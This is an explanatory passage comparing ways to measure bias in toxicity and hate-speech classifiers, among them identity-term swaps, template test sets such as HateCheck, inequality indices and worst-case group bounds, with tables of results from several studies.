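Both classifiers have a DEO of 48 points, but only the first scores comments partly on whom they mention, which Hardt and colleagues compare to profiling. FPR gaps, AUCs and calibration can't distinguish the two either, because they use the same three inputs as the DEO.

An evaluator can change a word in a comment and see how the classifier's score changes, which a lender can't do with an applicant's race. Replacing A's name with B's would lower the first classifier's score by 2 and leave the second's unchanged. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a well-known experiment of this kind from 2004, in which researchers answered American job advertisements with invented CVs that were randomly given African-American-sounding or white-sounding names. The CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks.

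### Swapping identity terms

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, call their version of this test counterfactual token fairness. For a text x with score f(x), the gap is

gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over the swapped versions x′

Each x′ is the same text with one identity term replaced by another from the list. The gap for a dataset is the average over all texts that contain a listed term.

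The table gives three toxicity classifiers' scores for one sentence and its swapped versions. The second classifier replaces every listed term with the same placeholder. The third was trained with a penalty for scoring swapped versions differently.

| Sentence | Ordinary | Placeholder | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
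| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

With the ordinary classifier, swapping "gay" for the other four terms changes the score by 0.96, 0.70, 0.52 and 0.94, so the gap for the first sentence is the average, 0.78. The sentence with "straight" has a gap of 0.42, even though its score is the lowest. The measure ignores the direction of each change, so an evaluator also has to look at the scores to see which group is worse off.

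The placeholder removes the gap between listed terms, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier that uses it flags four of the five harmless sentences instead of one. Like a DEO of zero, a swap gap of zero doesn't show that a classifier is accurate.

"Christian" has a different score in the placeholder column because Garg and colleagues left it off the training list. They trained the classifiers with 35 of Dixon and colleagues' 50 identity terms and kept the rest for testing. The strongest penalty reduced the gap on harmless comments from 0.140 to 0.002 for the training terms, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for the held-out terms. A developer can therefore get an excellent result on the listed terms while doing little for groups missing from the list.

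### When a swap changes the meaning

"That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good classifier should score them differently. The same applies to "black power" and "white power", which differ by one word. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that requiring equal scores for them can harm the more vulnerable group.

Their solution is to focus on short, harmless comments, where they expect such swaps to be rarer. This is sensible, but the DEO is calculated from toxic comments, so the swap test is less reliable for the false negatives that the DEO measures than for false positives.

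The reported TPR and FPR gaps are averages over all pairs of identity terms, measured on real comments from an internet forum.

| Training method | Swap gap, harmless comments | FPR gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Swapped copies added to the data | 0.127 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Weak penalty | 0.071 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Strong penalty | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

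The two methods that almost eliminated the swap gap also halved the FPR gap, but they raised the TPR gap by more than a third. The strong-penalty classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary one missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric swap, meaning the particular identity term helped make the comment toxic. This explains only about a third of the newly missed comments.

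Even when every swap makes sense, the two kinds of measure can disagree, because people don't write the same things about every group. Suppose abuse of group G consists mostly of slurs and abuse of group H mostly of insinuations. A classifier that catches slurs and misses insinuations, whoever the target is, has a swap gap of zero and a large DEO.

Swaps also change whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it. Garg and colleagues see this as an advantage because exchanging a word is well defined and changing a person's race isn't. But it means the test can't detect bias against African-American English. Sap and colleagues' two sentences about seeing someone yesterday are in effect a dialect swap, and someone who knows the dialect has to write each such pair by hand.

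### Test sets built from templates

Researchers can build sentences from templates, as Dixon and colleagues did, instead of altering real comments. They then know the group and toxicity label of every sentence, and all groups have the same base rate. However, nobody checked the labels of the sentences Dixon and colleagues built.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a smaller and more varied set, *HateCheck*. They interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate and reviewed earlier research, then wrote 29 tests, 18 for kinds of hate and 11 for harmless text that resembles it. For example, "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Five trained annotators judged each sentence, and at least four agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases. Röttger and colleagues deleted the disputed sentences and all others from the same templates, so that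 no group lost more sentences than another, which left 3,728 sentences.

The next table shows the share of correct decisions on the 421 template sentences for each group. The first two classifiers are BERT models trained on different collections of tweets, and SiftNinja was a commercial moderation service.

| Group | BERT, 24,783 tweets | BERT, 99,996 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
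| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 23.0% |
| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% | 26.4% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% | 25.9% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% | 26.6% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% | 23.0% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 27.6% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 25.9% |

The rows differ only in the group named, so harder sentences or worse labels can't explain the first classifier's failure on sentences about women. The two BERT models have the same design, so their different weaknesses must come from the tweets they were trained on. Wang and Song's test with identical sentences, described earlier, is a newer example of this approach, and it showed that some current language models miss hate against women.

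These figures combine hateful and harmless sentences, so they aren't TPRs. The small gaps in the last two columns are also less impressive than they look. SiftNinja caught only 9% of the hateful sentences in the set. Perspective caught 89.5%, but it correctly classified as non-hateful only 3.8% of sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die", whichever group they named.

The main weakness of templates is that each sentence has to work for every group, which excludes hate specific to one group, such as sexist clichés. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding such examples in future. Their set also lacks conversations, combined groups such as Black women, and slang from particular communities. They therefore warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness.

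Translating templates creates further gaps. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but drops the test for reclaimed slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. In the English set, Perspective correctly classified only 28.4% of the sentences in that test.

### Do swaps and group measures agree?

In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) calculated both kinds of measure for five versions of BERTje, a Dutch language model. They took 2,649 posts that contained at least one of 85 Dutch terms for social groups, swapped the terms in four ways, and trained a version of the model on each result. For the test, they translated 17 toxic and 17 harmless phrases from Dixon and colleagues' templates, such as "destroy" and "hug" followed by a group, and combined them with all 85 terms. They compared yes-or-no decisions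 instead of scores.

| Swaps used in training | Swap gap, toxic | Swap gap, harmless | Gap in share flagged | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Chosen freely by a language model | 0.26 | 0.011 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Chosen by a language model from the list | 0.32 | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Those at least as probable as the original text | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
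| Terms of the same type, from a dictionary | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

If we average the swap gaps for toxic and harmless sentences, the two kinds of measure agree fairly well. Both rank the fourth model first and the original model last. On toxic sentences alone, however, every retrained model had a larger swap gap than the original.

Bauer and colleagues don't report the DEO, but we can estimate it. Half of the sentences about each group are toxic, so the share flagged is the average of the TPR and the FPR. For the four retrained models, the equalized odds difference is about twice the gap in the share flagged, as we would expect if the groups had equal FPRs and differed only in their TPRs. The tiny swap gaps on harmless sentences also fit this explanation. In that case, the retrained models' DEOs are 0.11 to 0.36. By the same arithmetic, the original model's DEO is at least 0.2. The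 fourth model's DEO is therefore about half the original's or less, while its swap gap on toxic sentences is nearly twice as large.

The disagreement probably comes from the choice of groups. The group measures compare seven categories, such as nationality, gender and religion. "Moroccan" and "Dutch" are both nationalities, so a classifier could treat them in opposite ways without creating a gap between categories, but the swap gap would show the difference.

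I don't put much weight on the agreement either. Bauer and colleagues appear to have used the same 2,890 artificial sentences for both kinds of measure, so the result is weak evidence about real comments. Many of their training swaps were also nonsense. One method changed a Dutch expression for discrediting someone, literally "to make someone black", into "to make someone white".

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) offers a better test because it uses real comments, from Civil Comments. The researchers trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, in several ways. The table compares ordinary training with training that adds extra comments with the identity terms swapped. The groups are Black and white people, with 2,000 test comments each, and the TPR gap is the absolute DEO. All figures are in percentage points.

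| Classifier | Swap gap, ordinary | Swap gap, with swaps | TPR gap, ordinary | TPR gap, with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, race comments only | 3.17 | 0.50 | 10.04 | 18.45 |
| BERT, all comments | 3.99 | 0.60 | 8.44 | 20.35 |
| RoBERTa, race comments only | 2.56 | 0.82 | 15.46 | 15.91 |
| RoBERTa, all comments | 4.14 | 1.13 | 13.55 | 18.80 |

Each time, training on swapped comments cut the swap gap by at least two thirds, but the gap in true positive rate (TPR) grew. For gender and religion, the swap gap always fell, while the differences in TPR shrank in five of eight comparisons and grew in three.

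We can also rank the seven BERT classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained for each trait, once by swap gap and once by differences in TPR. The rank correlations are −0.64 for race, 0.07 for gender and −0.14 for religion, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With only seven classifiers, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero, and there is no sign that the classifier with the smallest swap gap also has the smallest DEO.

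Some of this disagreement may be noise in the TPRs. Wang and colleagues checked whether results on a validation set of 200 to 500 comments could predict the ranking on the test set. The swap gap predicted it, with a perfect correlation for the prompted language models, but the gaps between groups did no better than chance. Swaps measure something different from TPR gaps, but they have the advantage of being more stable. Each comment is compared with a swapped version of itself, so it doesn't matter that some comments are harder than others. TPR gaps compare different comments, and a few hundred comments contain too few toxic ones for a reliable estimate.

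Wang and colleagues also tried to find biased decisions without swapping identity terms. Occlusion, for example, removes the identity term and records how much the score changes. It matched the swap results fairly well for individual decisions, and a list of five pronouns worked about as well as one with 222 words per gender. Asking the language model whether stereotypes had influenced its decisions worked badly. Qwen3-4B flagged 86 of its 4,000 decisions, but the average swap gap was 0.065 points for those 86 and 2.59 for the rest.

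### Measures of inequality between individual comments

An evaluator without a list of identity terms can still ask how unevenly a classifier's errors are distributed. Economists measure income inequality with the generalised entropy index, and the same formula works for errors. The evaluator gives each comment a benefit b, with an average of μ, and calculates

index = average of ½ × ((b/μ)² − 1)

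From the commenters' point of view, the benefit b could be 1 for a correct decision, 0 for a harmless comment that the classifier flags, and 2 for a toxic comment that it misses. The index is 0.034 for the invented batch of 1,000 comments at the start, which has 45 false positives and 20 false negatives. A value of zero means that every comment has the same benefit.

The index is the sum of the inequality between groups and the inequality within them, however the evaluator defines the groups. A low value therefore guarantees that no grouping has a large inequality in average benefit. But one author's gain from missed abuse can offset another's loss from a false positive, so two groups can have the same average benefit and very different TPRs.

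Using only toxic comments doesn't solve this. If b is 1 for a caught comment and 0 for a missed one, the formula reduces to

index = ½ × (1/TPR − 1)

At a TPR of 0.80, the index is 0.125 whether the missed comments are spread evenly across groups or all concern one group, so it contains no information about the DEO.

### The worst result for any large group

Another approach is to calculate the worst result that any group of a given size could have. Suppose a classifier misses 20 of 100 toxic comments. If a group accounts for 40 of the 100, the worst case is that all 20 missed comments belong to it, which gives a TPR of 0.50.

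| Group's share of toxic comments | Lowest possible TPR |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.20 |
| 20% or less | 0 |

The guarantee covers every group of that size, including ones nobody has thought of. It is worthless for small groups, which need protection most, unless the classifier makes very few mistakes.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a related limit to train models. They consider every way of reweighting the data within a certain distance of the original, and minimise the highest average loss among them. If the distance is (1/α − 1)², where α is the smallest group's share, that loss is at least as high as the loss of any group. For yes-or-no errors with an overall error rate of p, the limit is

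p + (1/α − 1) × √(p(1 − p))

up to a maximum of 1. With p = 0.20 and α = 0.40, it is 0.80, even weaker than the 0.50 from simple counting. The method works better with losses that vary by degree, especially if everyone within a group has a similar loss.

Hashimoto and colleagues focused mainly on how disparities between groups grow over time. If a service works badly for a group, its members leave, the next version has less data about them, and it works even worse for them. In a simulation with two equal groups, ordinary training began with similar accuracy for both, but accuracy for one group usually collapsed after about 300 rounds of retraining. Their method kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

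They also tested text-completion software on tweets in African-American and white-aligned English, using survey answers from 1,000 participants. Their method raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the software from 70% to 85%. The method needs no group labels for training, unlike the Group DRO method in Surana's tests.

For toxicity, wrong labels are a serious obstacle. If raters call a friendly comment toxic and the classifier confidently disagrees, the comment has a very high loss and the method gives it extra weight. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that noisy data considerably weaken their limit. They also advise against using the method for decisions such as loans, because the worst-off part of the data may not match the groups known to suffer discrimination.

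### Searching for badly served clusters

A program can also search for the kinds of toxic comments that a classifier often misses. It converts each toxic comment into a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar numbers, then sorts the comments into clusters and calculates the classifier's TPR on each cluster. This can reveal a low TPR on comments that no list of identity terms would pick out, such as those in a dialect or with a new coded insult. It can still miss a low TPR for a group whose comments don't form a cluster. The lowest of many measured TPRs also tends to be below its true value, partly by chance, so the evaluator has to confirm it on new comments.

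The worst cluster need not be a demographic group. In Röttger and colleagues' tests, Perspective's accuracy differed by at most 1.2 points between the seven target groups but by 34 points between kinds of hateful sentence. It caught every direct threat, but only 74.0% of hateful sentences with spaces between the letters, 68.2% of those with digits in place of letters and 66.0% of those with slurs. A cluster search on such data would probably find errors on odd spellings and slurs. Those errors are worth fixing, but they would not show whether the classifier treats the seven groups fairly.

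A classifier can also perform badly for a group without performing badly on any one cluster. Abuse against Muslims, for example, may include threats, slurs and insinuations, and so be spread over a dozen clusters. If the TPR for this abuse were 10 points lower in each cluster, the other comments there would mask the difference. To find out whether the problem lies with a cluster or a group, someone has to read the comments and record whom they attack, which means adding group labels.
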